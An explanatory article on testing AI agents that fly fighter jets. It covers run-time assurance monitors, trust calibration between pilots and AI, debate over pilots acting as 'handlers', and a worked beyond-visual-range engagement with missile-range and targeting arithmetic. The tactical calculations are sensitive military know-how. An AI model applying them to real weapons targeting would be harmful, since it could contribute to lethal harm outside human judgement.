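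Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World* describes how the company put its agents through a structured series of tests before they flew. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, said that until an agent flies, "it's all guesswork". To correct faults found in flight, developers put the flight data back into the simulator, retrained the agents and returned them to the jet. The video describes reprogramming almost every day of the test periods. If the software changed that often, the 21 flights tested many versions a few times each, and the safety record of one version may not carry over to the next.

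### Run-time assurance

An aircraft without a cockpit cannot carry a safety pilot, and even on the X-62A the safety pilot may react too late. Engineers therefore use run-time assurance, in which a simple monitor tracks a complex controller, such as an AI agent, and overrides it near a limit. Engineers do not have to verify the agent if they can verify the monitor and its recovery manoeuvre.

Fighters already carry a version of this to protect human pilots. The F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system predicts the jet's path over the terrain. If it predicts a crash, it rolls the wings level and pulls up. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) identifies flying into the ground as the leading cause of F-16 deaths, partly because hard turns can make a pilot pass out.

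A monitor of this kind does not ask whether the aircraft is safe now. It keeps calculating what would happen if the recovery manoeuvre began at this moment. For a minimum altitude, the safety margin is

*m* = the smallest value of (predicted altitude − minimum altitude) during the recovery

The agent keeps control while *m* is well above zero. The recovery must also end in a condition the aircraft can hold indefinitely, such as level flight, because otherwise the monitor would only postpone the problem.

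Take a hypothetical limit of 5,000 feet and a jet diving at 800 feet per second, or about 545 miles an hour. The recovery consists of 1.5 seconds to roll the wings level, followed by a 5 G pull-up. About 1 G of that only offsets gravity, which leaves 4 G to bend the flight path upwards. If *V* is the speed, *γ* the dive angle and *g* the acceleration due to gravity (32.2 feet per second squared), the jet loses approximately

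1.5 × *V* × sin *γ* + *V*² × (1 − cos *γ*) / 4*g*

feet before it is level.

| Dive angle | Height lost in the roll | Height lost in the pull-up | Lowest altitude at which the monitor can act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30° | 600 ft | 670 ft | 6,270 ft |
| 60° | 1,040 ft | 2,480 ft | 8,520 ft |

An agent at 7,000 feet in the 30-degree dive still has 730 feet to spare, so the monitor does not intervene. In the 60-degree dive, 7,000 feet is already too low, because the jet would bottom out at about 3,480 feet. A monitor that only compared the current altitude with the limit would treat the two cases as equally safe. A real monitor would also act somewhat earlier than the table shows, to allow for errors in its model of the aircraft.

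The simplest monitors switch abruptly from the agent to the recovery manoeuvre. That suits an emergency, but in a dogfight near the altitude limit it could interrupt the agent repeatedly. Singletary and colleagues built a system called Guardrails that blends the two sets of commands instead. A number, *λ*, sets the blend. It is 0 when the pilot or agent has full control and 1 when the recovery manoeuvre does, and it rises as the margin shrinks. At 0.25, roughly a quarter of the command comes from the recovery manoeuvre and the rest from the pilot or agent.

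Singletary and colleagues tested Guardrails, a system that enforces flight limits, on the X-62A in 14 scenarios over five flights. The limits covered altitude, G and the edges of a permitted area, sometimes in combination. The pilot tried to break them, and the system kept the jet within them every time.

That is a harder test than routine flying, but the monitor was supervising a person. The evidence with a learned controller comes only from simulation, in the same group's earlier paper on collision avoidance. The monitor steered a simulated X-62A away from another aircraft while a neural network was flying. The network had learned to hold a steady height, heading and speed, which is much easier to supervise than a dogfight. The monitor also enforces only the limits that people have specified. Its mathematical guarantee depends on the model of the aircraft, so differences between simulation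 and flight affect the monitor too.

### Frank Kendall's flight

On 2 May 2024, Kendall, the Air Force Secretary, flew in the front seat of the X-62A. He had told a Senate hearing the month before that he planned to, and that he hoped neither he nor the pilot with him would be needed. The Associated Press and NBC watched on condition that they report nothing until the flight was over.

In *An AI-controlled fighter jet with the Air Force secretary onboard*, Copp (2024) reports for the AP that the flight lasted about an hour. The X-62A and a crewed F-16 came within 1,000 feet of each other, half the smallest separation announced for 2023, as each tried to force the other into a vulnerable position. Kendall felt up to five times the force of gravity.

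Kendall later said that they flew about 10 or 12 set-ups with three versions of the AI, and he started the automation each time with a button on his stick. The Air Force release by Hatch and Kozaitis says that the controls "remained untouched" by him and the safety pilot throughout. The two accounts are consistent if "untouched" means that neither of them steered, though Kendall still decided when each engagement began.

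After landing, Kendall told the AP he had seen enough to trust the still-learning AI to decide whether to launch weapons. He also said humans would always oversee the use of weapons, but he did not say whether they would approve each shot or supervise more generally.

Copp sets Kendall's remark against the concerns of arms control experts and humanitarian groups, who fear that AI could one day drop bombs without further human consultation and want tighter restrictions. The article quotes a warning from the International Committee of the Red Cross about "ceding life-and-death decisions to sensors and software". The warning was about autonomous weapons in general, and the flight did not test such decisions. The agents manoeuvred for a simulated shot at a jet already designated as the opponent, so they did not have to work out whether an unknown aircraft was an enemy or whether firing would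 be lawful. The ride could reasonably have raised Kendall's confidence in the AI's flying, but it gave him almost no evidence about the AI's judgement in using weapons.

Six days after the flight he was more guarded, telling a conference in Washington that the technology was "not quite ready yet". Air & Space Forces Magazine also reported his view that the laws of armed conflict already apply, and that the task is to hold the people who create, test and use such machines responsible.

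### Who won?

The Air Force and DARPA have not said who won the September 2023 dogfights. They gave no score in their April 2024 announcements, and Hefron declined to give reporters one because the results were classified. SlashGear quotes him as telling Defense News that the purpose was to show that the team could "safely test these AI agents". Gray said that anyone who focused on the dogfighting had missed the point, because the lessons applied to any task for an autonomous system.

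Kendall's account of his own flight is the closest thing to an official result. DefenseScoop quotes him as saying the AI had "roughly an even fight" against a very good pilot with two or three thousand hours of experience. He added that the AI would have done better against a less experienced pilot, which is plausible but was not tested.

Even if his description was accurate, it is weak evidence about skill. If there were 12 fights and each side won six, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the AI's chance of beating that pilot would be about 21 to 79 per cent. The three versions of the AI also shared those fights, so each would have flown only about four.

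Copp's article goes further, saying that some versions of the AI were "already beating human pilots in air-to-air combat". It gives no scores and does not name an official who said so. This does not contradict Kendall, since one version could win while another lost, and a program can win some fights without being better overall. By then the X-62A had made only about two dozen such flights since September 2023.

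The strongest claim came from Brandon Tseng, a co-founder of Shield AI, who told TWZ in April 2024 that the company's fighter AI was "superhuman" and won 99.9 per cent of its engagements. He did not say where they took place, but they were probably in a simulator. That rate means one loss in a thousand fights, and a dozen fights on each of two dozen real flights would total fewer than 300, shared among several developers.

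Later articles mixed up these accounts. The headline of Sandboxx's *The Air Force’s dogfighting AI is already roughly equal in skill* applied Kendall's remark about one pilot on one day to career pilots in general. SlashGear attributed the "about even" result to the Air Force and said it came from the 2023 dogfights, whose official result is still classified.

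## 2019 to 2026: Measuring how far pilots trust AI

The X-62A flights tested AI agents, but ACE also studied pilots. Defense One's *US Military Testing Whether Human Pilots Can Trust Robot Wingmen* (2019) reported that DARPA wanted to find out how well pilots and AI would trust each other in a dogfight, because it expected pilots to fly alongside increasingly capable drones. A pilot flying with drones has a wider battle to manage, and she can't do that if she feels she must watch every turn the software makes.

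*Toward Calibrating Trust in Autonomy* (Taylor, 2022) describes the work of SoarTech, the company that led ACE's early trust research. Taylor defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Trust is calibrated when it matches the software's reliability. A pilot who overtrusts the software leaves it in charge when she shouldn't, and one who undertrusts it takes over when it would have done better.

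Excess trust in automation has already contributed to deaths. *Data-Optimized Human-Machine Teaming With Robotic Wingmen*, published by the Pentagon information service DSIAC, recounts a series of friendly-fire incidents with the Patriot, a ground-based air defence system that keeps a human in the loop. It attributes them to excess trust, which in practice made the Patriot a fully autonomous weapon. Trust was probably not the only cause, since the article also lists poor training, too little time to think and a weak understanding of the system among the problems common to such incidents.

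### A definition in three probabilities

Taylor borrows a more exact definition from two researchers, Okamura and Yamada. It compares three numbers for a given task:

- *P*auto is the probability that the agent will succeed.
- *P*man is the probability that the pilot would succeed by hand.
- *P*trust is the pilot's own estimate of *P*auto.

A pilot overtrusts the agent when *P*trust > *P*man > *P*auto, meaning she thinks the agent is better than she is, but it is worse. She undertrusts it when *P*trust < *P*man < *P*auto.

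Suppose a pilot would win 70 per cent of fights from a certain position. If the agent would win 60 per cent and she believes it would win 80, she overtrusts it. If it would win 90 per cent and she believes it would win 50, she undertrusts it. But if it would win 90 per cent and she believes it would win 75, neither term applies, because she still correctly lets the agent fly even though her estimate is 15 points too low. The definition counts a mistaken belief only when it leads her to make the wrong choice about who flies.

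That makes it practical, but the definition treats the pilot's view of her own ability as accurate, which it may not be. All three numbers can also change within seconds. An agent may be excellent in a head-on pass but poor at defending itself, and a pilot who trusts it equally in both situations will then be wrong in at least one.

### Counting takeovers

Researchers would need to count how often the agent would make a serious error, how often the pilot takes over, and how often the two coincide. In an invented example, an agent flies 100 engagements and would make a serious error in 10 of them. The pilot watching it takes over in 30 engagements, including 8 of those 10.

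| | Agent would have erred | Agent would have flown correctly | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot takes over | 8 | 22 | 30 |
| Pilot leaves the agent in control | 2 | 68 | 70 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

The pilot misses 2 errors and makes 22 needless takeovers, so she overtrusts the agent on some occasions and undertrusts it on others. A single trust score would be misleading. She takes control three times as often as she needs to, which by itself would suggest only undertrust.

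The number of takeovers alone is also a poor guide to how well a pilot judges the agent. A pilot who took over in 30 of the 100 engagements at random would catch only about 3 of the 10 errors, yet would have the same 30 per cent takeover rate as the pilot who can tell when the agent is about to fail.

Whether her takeovers help depends on how well she then flies. If she succeeds in a fraction *q* of them, the pilot and agent together succeed in

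68 + 30 × *q*

engagements out of 100. The agent alone would succeed in 90. Her takeovers therefore improve the result only if *q* is above 22/30, or about 73 per cent. If she succeeds in 60 per cent of them, the total falls to 86, and she would have done better to keep her hands off the controls.

Flight tests can't fill in this table directly, because once a pilot has taken over, nobody sees what the agent would have done next. Researchers can replay the moment in a simulator, but the result depends on the simulator's accuracy. This is one reason studies rely on indirect signs of trust, such as where a pilot looks.

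What pilots say is another sign of their trust, but it can differ from what they do. A pilot may call an agent reliable and still take over whenever the other jet gets close. Others leave an agent in control even though they don't trust it. Hartzler, Scielzo and colleagues, who studied people working with autonomous drones, warn that a high workload can lead an operator to rely on a system that doesn't warrant it. On camera, that operator would look the same as one who trusts the system, because both leave it alone.

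### ACE's experiments in real jets

In its contract announcement, SoarTech named its ACE project ACE-TRUST and listed Collins Aerospace, United Technologies Research Center and the University of Iowa's Operator Performance Laboratory as partners. The laboratory's aircraft include L-29 Delfins, small jet trainers designed in Czechoslovakia. Its news item *OPL helps DARPA capture 'trust data' for new AI dogfighting* describes the laboratory's part in the project as data collection. According to the Corridor Business Journal's *UI flight expert briefs DARPA on AI in aerial combat*, the aim was to learn whether pilots trusted the AI or took back the controls.

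*Towards Human Objective Real-Time Trust of Autonomy Measures for Combat Aviation* (Highland, Schnell and colleagues, 2022) reports the main published experiment, which tested whether trust could be measured during a dogfight instead of by asking pilots afterwards. The experiment was small, with nine pilots and nine scenarios in live flight. In each scenario, an autonomous agent controlled the pilot's own jet in a dogfight. The pilot monitored the agent while working as a "mission manager", a second task that competed for attention.

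The researchers tracked the pilots' eyes, their mental workload and their performance on the second task. From these and the controls they derived three possible signs of trust:

- whether the pilot disengaged the agent
- how the pilot divided visual attention between checking the agent and everything else, which they call the cross-check ratio
- how hard the pilot was working mentally from moment to moment

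The reasoning is that a pilot who trusts the agent will get on with the second task instead of repeatedly looking up to watch the fight. A pilot who watches the fight for 45 seconds of a minute has only 15 left for managing the mission. Highland and colleagues checked the three signs against standard trust questionnaires and concluded that pilots' trust can be measured in real time.

But each sign has other possible causes. *An exploration of pilot workload and attention in autonomously piloted fighter aircraft* (Thompson, 2022), a master's thesis from the same university, investigated which parts of a dogfight drive a pilot's workload while an AI flies. Possible factors included the distance between the jets, their relative positions and the information on the pilot's displays. If workload rises whenever another aircraft passes close by, a high reading may have little to do with doubts about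 the software. Pilots also look at nearby aircraft out of habit and for good reason.

Highland and colleagues left it to future work to sort their measurements into appropriate trust, overtrust and undertrust. In the invented example, they had found ways to detect that the pilot was uneasy, but had not yet established whether she was uneasy at the right moments. This was still useful, because a system meant to correct a pilot's trust in flight must first measure it. Nine pilots are too few to support a general claim about how far fighter pilots trust AI.

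A later experiment tried to change pilots' behaviour as well as measure it. In *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft*, Smith and Schnell (2026) had pilots do non-flying combat tasks during live manoeuvres, with and without a new system that helped them divide their attention. With the system, the pilots performed better, reported more trust and had a lower workload. DARPA's ACE programme paid for part of the work.

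The jets and the manoeuvres were real, but the agents were only "simulated to be in control of the aircraft". This was a sensible compromise for a study of attention, because the pilots felt real turns, unlike the F-16 pilot in the AlphaDogfight final, and unproven software didn't have to fly a jet. But it also limits what the result can show about AI. A learned agent can fail in ways that no human pilot would, and a pilot who has never met such a failure has had no chance to learn to spot it.

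The rise in trust is an improvement only if the software is reliable enough to justify it. Suppose that a new display cuts a pilot's needless takeovers from 22 to 10 but raises her missed errors from 2 to 5. She would report more trust, feel less busy and have more time for her other tasks. Whether the display was an improvement overall would depend on how serious the three extra missed errors were. The best evidence would be a count of the errors pilots caught with and without the aid.

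### What to show the pilot

SoarTech worked on displays meant to keep trust at the right level. Taylor describes a prototype in a virtual-reality headset. The pilot was busy with other work but could take over from the agent at any time. The display added three cues to the usual height, speed and heading.

A situation indicator showed whether the agent classed its position as attacking, defending or neutral, and which way the fight was going. A win estimate gave the agent's chance of winning, such as 75 per cent in the next 30 seconds. Separate software calculated this figure from the agent's earlier performance in similar situations. A third cue warned the pilot which way the jet was about to turn and how hard, with a spoken alert before high G.

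Pilots found the situation indicator useful, though some wanted to see it only when the agent was on the defensive. That preference fits the advice of Okamura and Yamada, whose experiment showed people a cue only when their trust seemed to need correcting. Other research that Taylor cites, by McGuirl and Sarter, found a benefit from showing a system's confidence continuously. Both approaches can cause problems in a fighter. A constant display takes up scarce space in the pilot's view, and pilots may come to dread a display that appears only when things go badly.

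The win estimate turned out to be hard to compute. It is also hard to check. If the display is honest, the agent should win three quarters of the fights in which it shows 75 per cent. To confirm this to within 10 percentage points at 95 per cent confidence, testers would need about

1.96² × 0.75 × 0.25 / 0.10² ≈ 72

independent fights at that one reading, and a similar effort for other readings. They would have to repeat the work whenever a new version of the agent behaved differently. Taylor says that an unreliable estimate is not useful, and suggests combining the agent's assessment of itself with an outside one.

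A bad display can make pilots distrust an agent that is flying well. The manoeuvre warning was not fully working when pilots tried the prototype, and Taylor expected it to matter more in a real jet, where a sudden turn is hard on the body. He also found that agents from different developers did not all supply the same data, and that they reassessed the fight so often that the display had to slow the updates so that a person could read them.

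His slides are a developer's account of its own prototype, and they report pilots' opinions without scores. They conclude that a display that calibrates trust must sometimes prompt the pilot to trust the agent less, which is easy to forget in a programme that wants pilots to accept AI. Halldale's *DARPA Selects SoarTech to Measure Human* reports that SoarTech's next step was to compare its model of pilots' trust with what the dogfighting software could do.

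### An override that pilots already fly with

F-16 pilots already fly with an automatic ground collision avoidance system, which monitors their flying and can take the controls from them. In the ACE experiments the roles are reversed, and the pilot supervises the software and decides when to step in.

The monitor can make the same two mistakes. It can miss an error and let the jet crash, or it can take over needlessly and pull up when the pilot doesn't want it to. Engineers have to trade one against the other. In the earlier example of a jet in a 30-degree dive above a 5,000-foot limit, the monitor had to act by about 6,270 feet. An extra 1,000 feet of margin would make a missed error less likely, but the monitor would then interrupt a pilot who planned to start her own recovery at 7,000 feet, which would have been soon enough. After a few such interruptions, she would have good reason to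 want the system switched off.

*Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) treated the system as a problem of trust as well as engineering. The team included researchers from the Air Force Research Laboratory, NASA and California State University, Northridge, and a member of the fighter test force at Edwards. A 2022 briefing on trust hosted by the FAA, the US civil aviation regulator, dates the system to 2014.

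Ground collision avoidance is good evidence that a fighter pilot can fly with a machine that overrules her, but much weaker evidence that pilots will come to trust a dogfighting agent. The collision system has one job, which it does rarely and always in the same way. After it acts, engineers can work out from the jet's recorded path whether the jet would have hit the ground. They can't similarly calculate whether an agent was right to turn left in a dogfight, because that depends on what the opponent would have done.

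The briefing compares combat autonomy with self-driving cars, and separates performance (whether a system can do what is required) from trust (whether people expect it to). It notes that Waymo announced in 2020 that its self-driving cars had covered tens of billions of miles in simulation. ACE's agents had also flown billions of simulations. Car companies can follow simulation with many ordinary journeys, but an air force can't practise against a real enemy until there is a war.

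### Trusting advice

When software only advises a pilot, she must decide whether to believe it. Scielzo and Lin (2025), in *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust*, tested this in an F-16 simulator. Their 28 participants were 14 military pilots, who averaged about 1,600 flight hours, and 14 people with almost no flying experience. Each led four simulated uncrewed aircraft on missions to find and attack enemy air defences.

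Every mission had five radar contacts, some real targets and some decoys. A tablet in the cockpit combined the drones' sensor data into a confidence score for each contact. A score above 80 per cent counted as a recommendation to attack. Participants could also open the data from each drone and check the score for themselves. Afterwards the tablet showed them whether they had been right.

The researchers secretly varied the quality of the advice. According to the paper's text, the advice was good throughout one mission and bad throughout another. A third mission had three good recommendations followed by two bad ones, and a fourth had three bad ones followed by two good ones. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 5 on the tablet, which blinked if they went 45 seconds without entering a rating.

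| | Missions with good or initially good advice | Missions with bad or initially bad advice |
|---|---|---|
| Average trust, from 1 to 5 | 3.82 | 2.37 |
| Followed the advice | More often | Less often |
| Told targets from decoys | More accurately | Less accurately |

Participants trusted the advice more when it was better, but they still misidentified more contacts when the combined score was wrong, even though they could inspect the sensor data themselves. Judging how far to trust the advice was also easier than it would be in combat. Participants soon learned whether each decision had been correct, while a pilot who fires at a distant radar in wartime may never find out what it was.

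Scielzo and Lin also conclude that first impressions matter, because trust ratings stayed high in a mission that began with good advice, even after the advice went bad. Their design can't separate the effect of the order from the effect of the amount of good advice, because the mission that started well had three good recommendations out of five and the one that started badly had two. A stronger test would use the same number of good recommendations in both missions and change only the order.

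The paper's text and its design table also disagree about which mission started well. In the table, the mission that started well according to the text is bad throughout, and the bad mission starts with two good recommendations. The text's version fits the results much better and is probably correct, but a reader would need the original data to be sure.

The study also shows a gap between stated trust and behaviour. Participants' trust ratings during the missions had no statistically significant correlation with their performance or with how often they followed the advice. Their answers to a questionnaire after each mission had a correlation of 0.48 with following the advice and 0.41 with identifying contacts correctly. Even the stronger correlation means that stated trust accounted for only about 23 per cent of the variation in behaviour. Some of that link must come from the advice itself,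 since good advice raises trust and also makes it easier to be right. In their discussion, Scielzo and Lin nevertheless say that both measures of trust were related to performance.

Their attempt to measure trust from bodily signals mostly failed. The simulator's metal shell blocked the wristbands' wireless signal, and the surviving heart data came only from the pilots. Heart rates differed around the moments when participants learned whether they had been right, but the difference was about 7 per cent of the normal spread. With thousands of readings, a difference that small can be statistically significant but useless for telling whether a particular pilot trusts a particular drone.

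CAE, which sells military training and simulators, funded the study and employs both its authors. An earlier CAE study, by Hartzler and colleagues, found that the same kind of rating did track whether people followed, checked or rejected advice in a civilian search-and-rescue task. Together, the two results suggest that such ratings are worth collecting but can't replace a record of what people do. The claim that CAE has validated its rating for fighter pilots is based on the company's own research.

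### Teammate, tool or trained animal

Officers and researchers also disagree about how pilots should think of such software. Many call it a teammate. In an article on autonomous wingmen for naval aviation, the U.S. Naval Institute makes the case for building trust roughly the way aviators already build it in each other and in their aircraft. Aviators trust a colleague they don't know because she has passed the same long training and tests. They trust a jet because of their own hours in it, its diagnostics and a ground crew member's signature on the preflight checks.

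The article proposes extending all of this to AI. The Navy would certify each combination of software, aircraft and mission separately, just as qualifying on the F/A-18 does not allow a pilot to fly a P-8 patrol plane. Flight schools would introduce students to autonomous aircraft. Specialists in each unit would explain the software's decisions, and the aircraft would report its own faults. Aviators would also learn which conditions make the software's judgement less reliable, a quality the article calls AI "humility".

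Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, doubts that explanations can carry so much weight. A philosopher of military technology, he proposes that people should start by treating opaque AI systems somewhat like military working dogs, and themselves as "handlers" instead of "users". His argument runs as follows:

1. An AI system adapts to its surroundings without complete knowledge of them, so it will always be partly unpredictable. The more advanced systems also tend to be harder to understand.
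2. Explanations don't remove the problem. They can be wrong or misleading, and a person has to trust an explanation before it can help.
3. Trust doesn't require transparency in any case. People trust each other without seeing into each other's minds.
4. That trust grows from familiarity. A dog's owner may trust it more than an animal psychologist would, though the psychologist knows more about why dogs behave as they do.
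5. Armies already work with capable, well-trained partners that sometimes disobey. A dog handler expects this, watches for signs of trouble and answers for what the dog does.

Wood concludes that the people who will command an AI system should take part in its training. They should see its mistakes, try to trick it and stay involved when engineers repair or retrain it. By the time it is used in combat, they should have a feel for when it is about to go wrong. He also makes the handler responsible for the system's actions and for calling off an attack that looks unlawful.

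Wood accepts that the comparison breaks down in several ways. A frightened dog makes a mistake by itself, whereas a fault in shared software can appear in every aircraft at once. An enemy can jam an AI system or corrupt its training data. Handlers may also grow too fond of their machines. He cites a report of a bomb-disposal soldier who ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to rescue a robot, even though such robots are meant to keep soldiers out of danger.

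PsyPost's *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms* covers Air Force research into the "pull-down effect", in which one unit's fault lowers trust in the others. That reaction would usually be unfair to dogs, but when four drones run the same program, a fault in one is real evidence about the other three, and a pilot would be wrong to trust them as much as before. One of the researchers cautioned that the study was small and needs repeating.

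Wood disagrees with the teaming side less than his comparison suggests. He rejects the words "user" and "tool", and recommends that handlers regard AI systems as teammates while remembering that the systems are not moral agents and that the humans are in charge. The Naval Institute article also calls for long practice with the software. The remaining dispute is whether a pilot's trust should be based mainly on familiarity or on tests and explanations.

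The best reply to Wood comes from Maj. Greg Search, the first Air Force pilot to operate a Collaborative Combat Aircraft, the YFQ-42A. In *A Rulebook for Surprises*, Search (2026) agrees with Wood's description of the job, writing that a single keystroke turned him from a pilot into "something like a dog handler". But he thinks mathematics may be more useful than intuition for judging what the aircraft will do. He wants the Air Force to measure how reliable an agent is at each kind of task, give operators a map of the results and write a manual based on it.

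He has two strong reasons. First, human intuition about difficulty doesn't transfer to agents. A pilot could easily patrol an area after one corner of it had closed, but for an agent trained on rectangles, the new shape may be much harder to handle than a switch to another type of mission. Second, software changes, and a bug in the latest update can make even a well-trained agent fail. Dogs don't change this abruptly, but developers reprogrammed the X-62A's agents almost daily during test periods. A handler's feel for last week's version could be worse than none, because it would make her confident about software that had since changed.

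Search describes the first live flight of the autonomy software on one of these aircraft. The agent had to hold a height and speed inside a set area and decide for itself which way to turn. It made an inappropriate turn, and Search ordered it onto a planned heading to reduce the risk of a collision. That was plainly the right decision in a test, where a needless takeover wastes a few minutes, but a needless takeover in combat might lose the fight. Search argues that operators will need to expect behaviour that is "both correct and unexpected". An operator who overrides every unexpected move gives up the main advantage of an agent over a remotely controlled drone.

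He also wants the manual to account for how busy the operator is. A pilot racing to intercept an enemy might be able to send her drone only one command every five minutes. An agent that is safe under constant supervision may be unsafe under those conditions. This agrees with the ACE experiments, which gave pilots a second task because pilots who lead drones normally have to divide their attention.

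Search acknowledges a weakness in his approach. A measured probability applies only if the test conditions resemble the fight, and an enemy will try to make sure they don't. When the sensors are jammed and the agent's reliability in those conditions hasn't been measured, somebody still has to judge whether to let it continue. Experience of its past failures should help, and Wood's handlers would have that experience. On present evidence, though, measurement should come first and intuition should fill the gaps. Wood offers no experiment showing that handlers' intuitions about AI are accurate, and the participants in CAE's simulator were not good enough at spotting bad advice to make up for it.

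Researchers could settle much of this with a table like the one in the invented example. They could train one group of pilots as handlers and give another group only the measured reliability figures. Both groups would supervise the same agent through the same 100 engagements, and the researchers would count the missed errors and needless takeovers. They could then update the software without telling either group what had changed, and repeat the test.

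## 2025 and 2026: AI pilots move from dogfights to sensors and missiles

The agents that fought dogfights in 2020 and 2023 never had to find their opponent. The Air Force later disclosed that even the X-62A and the crewed F-16 exchanged data throughout their dogfights, according to The War Zone's *X-62A Toting Infrared Search And Track Pod Used Its AI ‘Brain’*. An enemy beyond visual range sends no such data, so an agent has to find it with sensors.

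The ALPHA software had fought at these distances in a simulator in 2015, with noisy simulated sensors, and the Air Force Research Laboratory's agents had done so on the X-62A in December 2022, against simulated opponents. In 2025 and 2026, testers had agents use real sensors to look for real aircraft.

### Why distance changes the problem

A dogfighting agent receives the state of the fight, and its policy chooses an action based on that state. Beyond visual range, the agent has only its observations, which several different situations could have produced. It therefore needs a *belief*, a set of probabilities for the situations it might be in, which it updates with each new observation. Developers can program these updates or train a neural network with memory to learn something similar.

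Suppose that an agent's radar shows an aircraft that could be real or could be a false track created by a jammer. The update follows Bayes' rule:

odds after an observation = odds before × (chance of the observation if the aircraft is real / chance of it if the track is false)

The agent starts with even odds that the aircraft is real and looks at the same spot with an infrared sensor. The sensor would detect a real aircraft 90 per cent of the time, and would give a false detection 10 per cent of the time when nothing is there. A detection raises the odds to 9 to 1, and an empty view lowers them to 1 to 9. This is one reason to carry both sensors. The War Zone adds that infrared sensors are unaffected by radio jamming, can pick up stealthy aircraft, and give off no signal that would warn them.

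The gun in the AlphaDogfight simulator did damage at once, but a missile fired from far away can take 30 seconds or more to arrive, which makes it harder for an agent to learn when to fire. The specialist policies in Lockheed Martin's AlphaDogfight agent discounted later rewards so steeply that a hit 30 seconds after launch would be worth less than a millionth of an immediate one, so an agent would have almost no reason to fire. For the selector, which made fewer decisions a second, the same hit would be worth about 5 per cent of an immediate one. Developers of long-range agents therefore have to discount later rewards less steeply or let the agent make its big decisions less often.

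Long-range fights also tend to involve several aircraft, which have to divide the work. Suppose two agents face two targets, and each agent fires one missile with a 70 per cent chance of hitting. They will destroy an average of 1.4 aircraft if they fire at different targets, but only 0.91 if they fire at the same one. Agents that chose at random would pick the same target half the time and average about 1.16. To do better, they need a data link, which an enemy may jam, or a shared rule for dividing targets, which works only if both agents detect the same targets.

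### One engagement, from detection to evasion

This invented engagement uses round numbers to keep the arithmetic easy. An agent flies a fighter, and the pilot on board decides whether to fire. A second friendly fighter flies five nautical miles to one side. All the aircraft fly at 1,000 feet per second, or about 590 knots. Both sides' missiles average 3,000 feet per second and run out of energy after 25 nautical miles, or about 50 seconds.

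**Detection.** At 40 nautical miles, the agent's infrared sensor picks up a source of heat. The sensor measures its direction well but not its distance. The agent can estimate the distance by comparing its own bearing with the second fighter's, because the two lines of sight cross at the target. If *R* is the distance, *b* the gap between the two fighters and *σ* the error in each bearing (in radians), the typical error in the distance is roughly

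√2 × *R*² × *σ* / *b*

Two fighters flying five miles apart, with a bearing error of a tenth of a degree, could locate the target to within about 0.8 nautical miles. If they flew one mile apart, the position error would be nearly 4 nautical miles.

To track an aircraft, the agent estimates its speed and heading from repeated sightings, but the estimate soon goes out of date. If cloud hides the aircraft for 20 seconds, it could be anywhere within 3.3 nautical miles of its last known position. When a heat source reappears, the agent must judge whether it is the same aircraft.

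To identify an aircraft, the agent estimates how likely it is to be hostile from its behaviour, its radar emissions and any reports from other friendly aircraft. The agent also has to estimate what the other pilot knows, because a pilot who has not noticed the agent will probably keep flying straight, while one who has may be preparing to shoot.

**The shot.** The distance at which a missile can hit depends on what the opponent does after the launch. The missile gains 4,000 feet per second on an aircraft that is flying towards it, but only 2,000 on one that is flying away. If the opponent could turn around instantly, the limits would be:

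| Opponent's response | Farthest launch that can still hit |
|---|---|
| Keeps coming | 33 nautical miles |
| Turns away after 10 seconds | 20 nautical miles |
| Turns away at once | 17 nautical miles |

The agent therefore has to guess how quickly the opponent will react, which no sensor can measure beforehand. It cues the pilot to fire at 20 nautical miles. If she takes three seconds to decide, the jets will be a mile closer by the time she fires. The shorter range improves both her shot and the opponent's.

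Many radar-guided missiles need updates on the target's position until they are close enough to detect it with their own sensors. The agent estimates how much longer its missile will need these updates and keeps the jet's sensors on the opponent for that long. Turning away early protects the jet, but the missile may miss. The second fighter could take over sending the updates if the data link still works.

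The agent may also have to evade a missile fired by its opponent. By the same arithmetic, the agent has about ten seconds to turn away from a shot taken at 20 nautical miles, and it may not have detected the launch. If it runs from every possible missile, an opponent can drive it off by pretending to fire, but if it waits until it is certain, it will sometimes turn too late. After turning away, it has to estimate when the missile has run out of energy so that it can come back safely. It also has to judge whether its own shot hit, and the only evidence may be that a track has disappeared.

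### Centaur on the Gripen E

In 2025 Saab tested Centaur, an agent from the German defence technology company Helsing, on parts of this sequence in a real fighter. The tests were part of Project Beyond, which Sweden's defence procurement agency pays for. Felstead (2025) reports in *Saab achieves a first, flying a Gripen E with Helsing’s Centaur AI* that Centaur takes in the mission plan, the rules of engagement, sensor data and orders from command and control. It can manoeuvre the jet, engage targets and communicate with other aircraft.

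Saab (2025) announced three flights, the first on 28 May and the third on 3 June. In the third, Centaur flew a Gripen E against a real, crewed Gripen D, an older version of the fighter. The team varied the starting distance, the speeds and the angles between the jets. Helsing (2025) said a safety pilot could take back control at any time.

Other accounts of the earlier flights differ. Felstead dates all three flights to 28 May, which contradicts both companies. Shephard's *Saab and Helsing hail world-first as Gripen E aircraft flies with ‘Centaur’* (2025) reports that the first two took place "via a simulator", but Saab describes all three as flights of a Gripen E. The first two may have been real flights against a simulated opponent, and only the third is clearly documented as a test against a real aircraft.

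The pilot on board controlled the simulated weapons. Saab said Centaur "cued the pilot to fire", while Helsing wrote that it "gave fire commands to the pilot". Helsing's wording sounds more like an order, but in both accounts a person was in the loop for the shot. Felstead lists the delivery of missiles among the things Centaur is built to do, so leaving the shot to the pilot was a choice about what Centaur was allowed to do.

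Centaur had more help than an agent might get in a war. The War Zone's *Saab's Gripen Tests AI In Long-Range Air-To-Air Engagements* (2025) reports that a radar aircraft supplied both sides with targeting data and handled command and control. In some runs, the team cut off the command-and-control data to test how Centaur would perform without it. Those runs came closest to the problem of partial information, because the agent had to rely more on its own jet's sensors. Saab did not publish how Centaur performed in those runs or who won any of the engagements.

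Helsing nevertheless wrote that Centaur already offers "human-level capabilities" for controlling aircraft in complex missions. Marcus Wandt, Saab's chief innovation officer and a test pilot who flew with the agent, told reporters it was no longer "a given" that a human pilot would beat an AI-supported opponent, and that the pilots who still had a chance would soon lose it. Both claims may be right, but neither company has given scores to support them. Saab also has a financial interest in Helsing's success. Breaking Defense's *In first, Saab tests AI-enabled combat capability on Gripen jets* reports that Saab invested €75 million in Helsing and owns 5 per cent of it.

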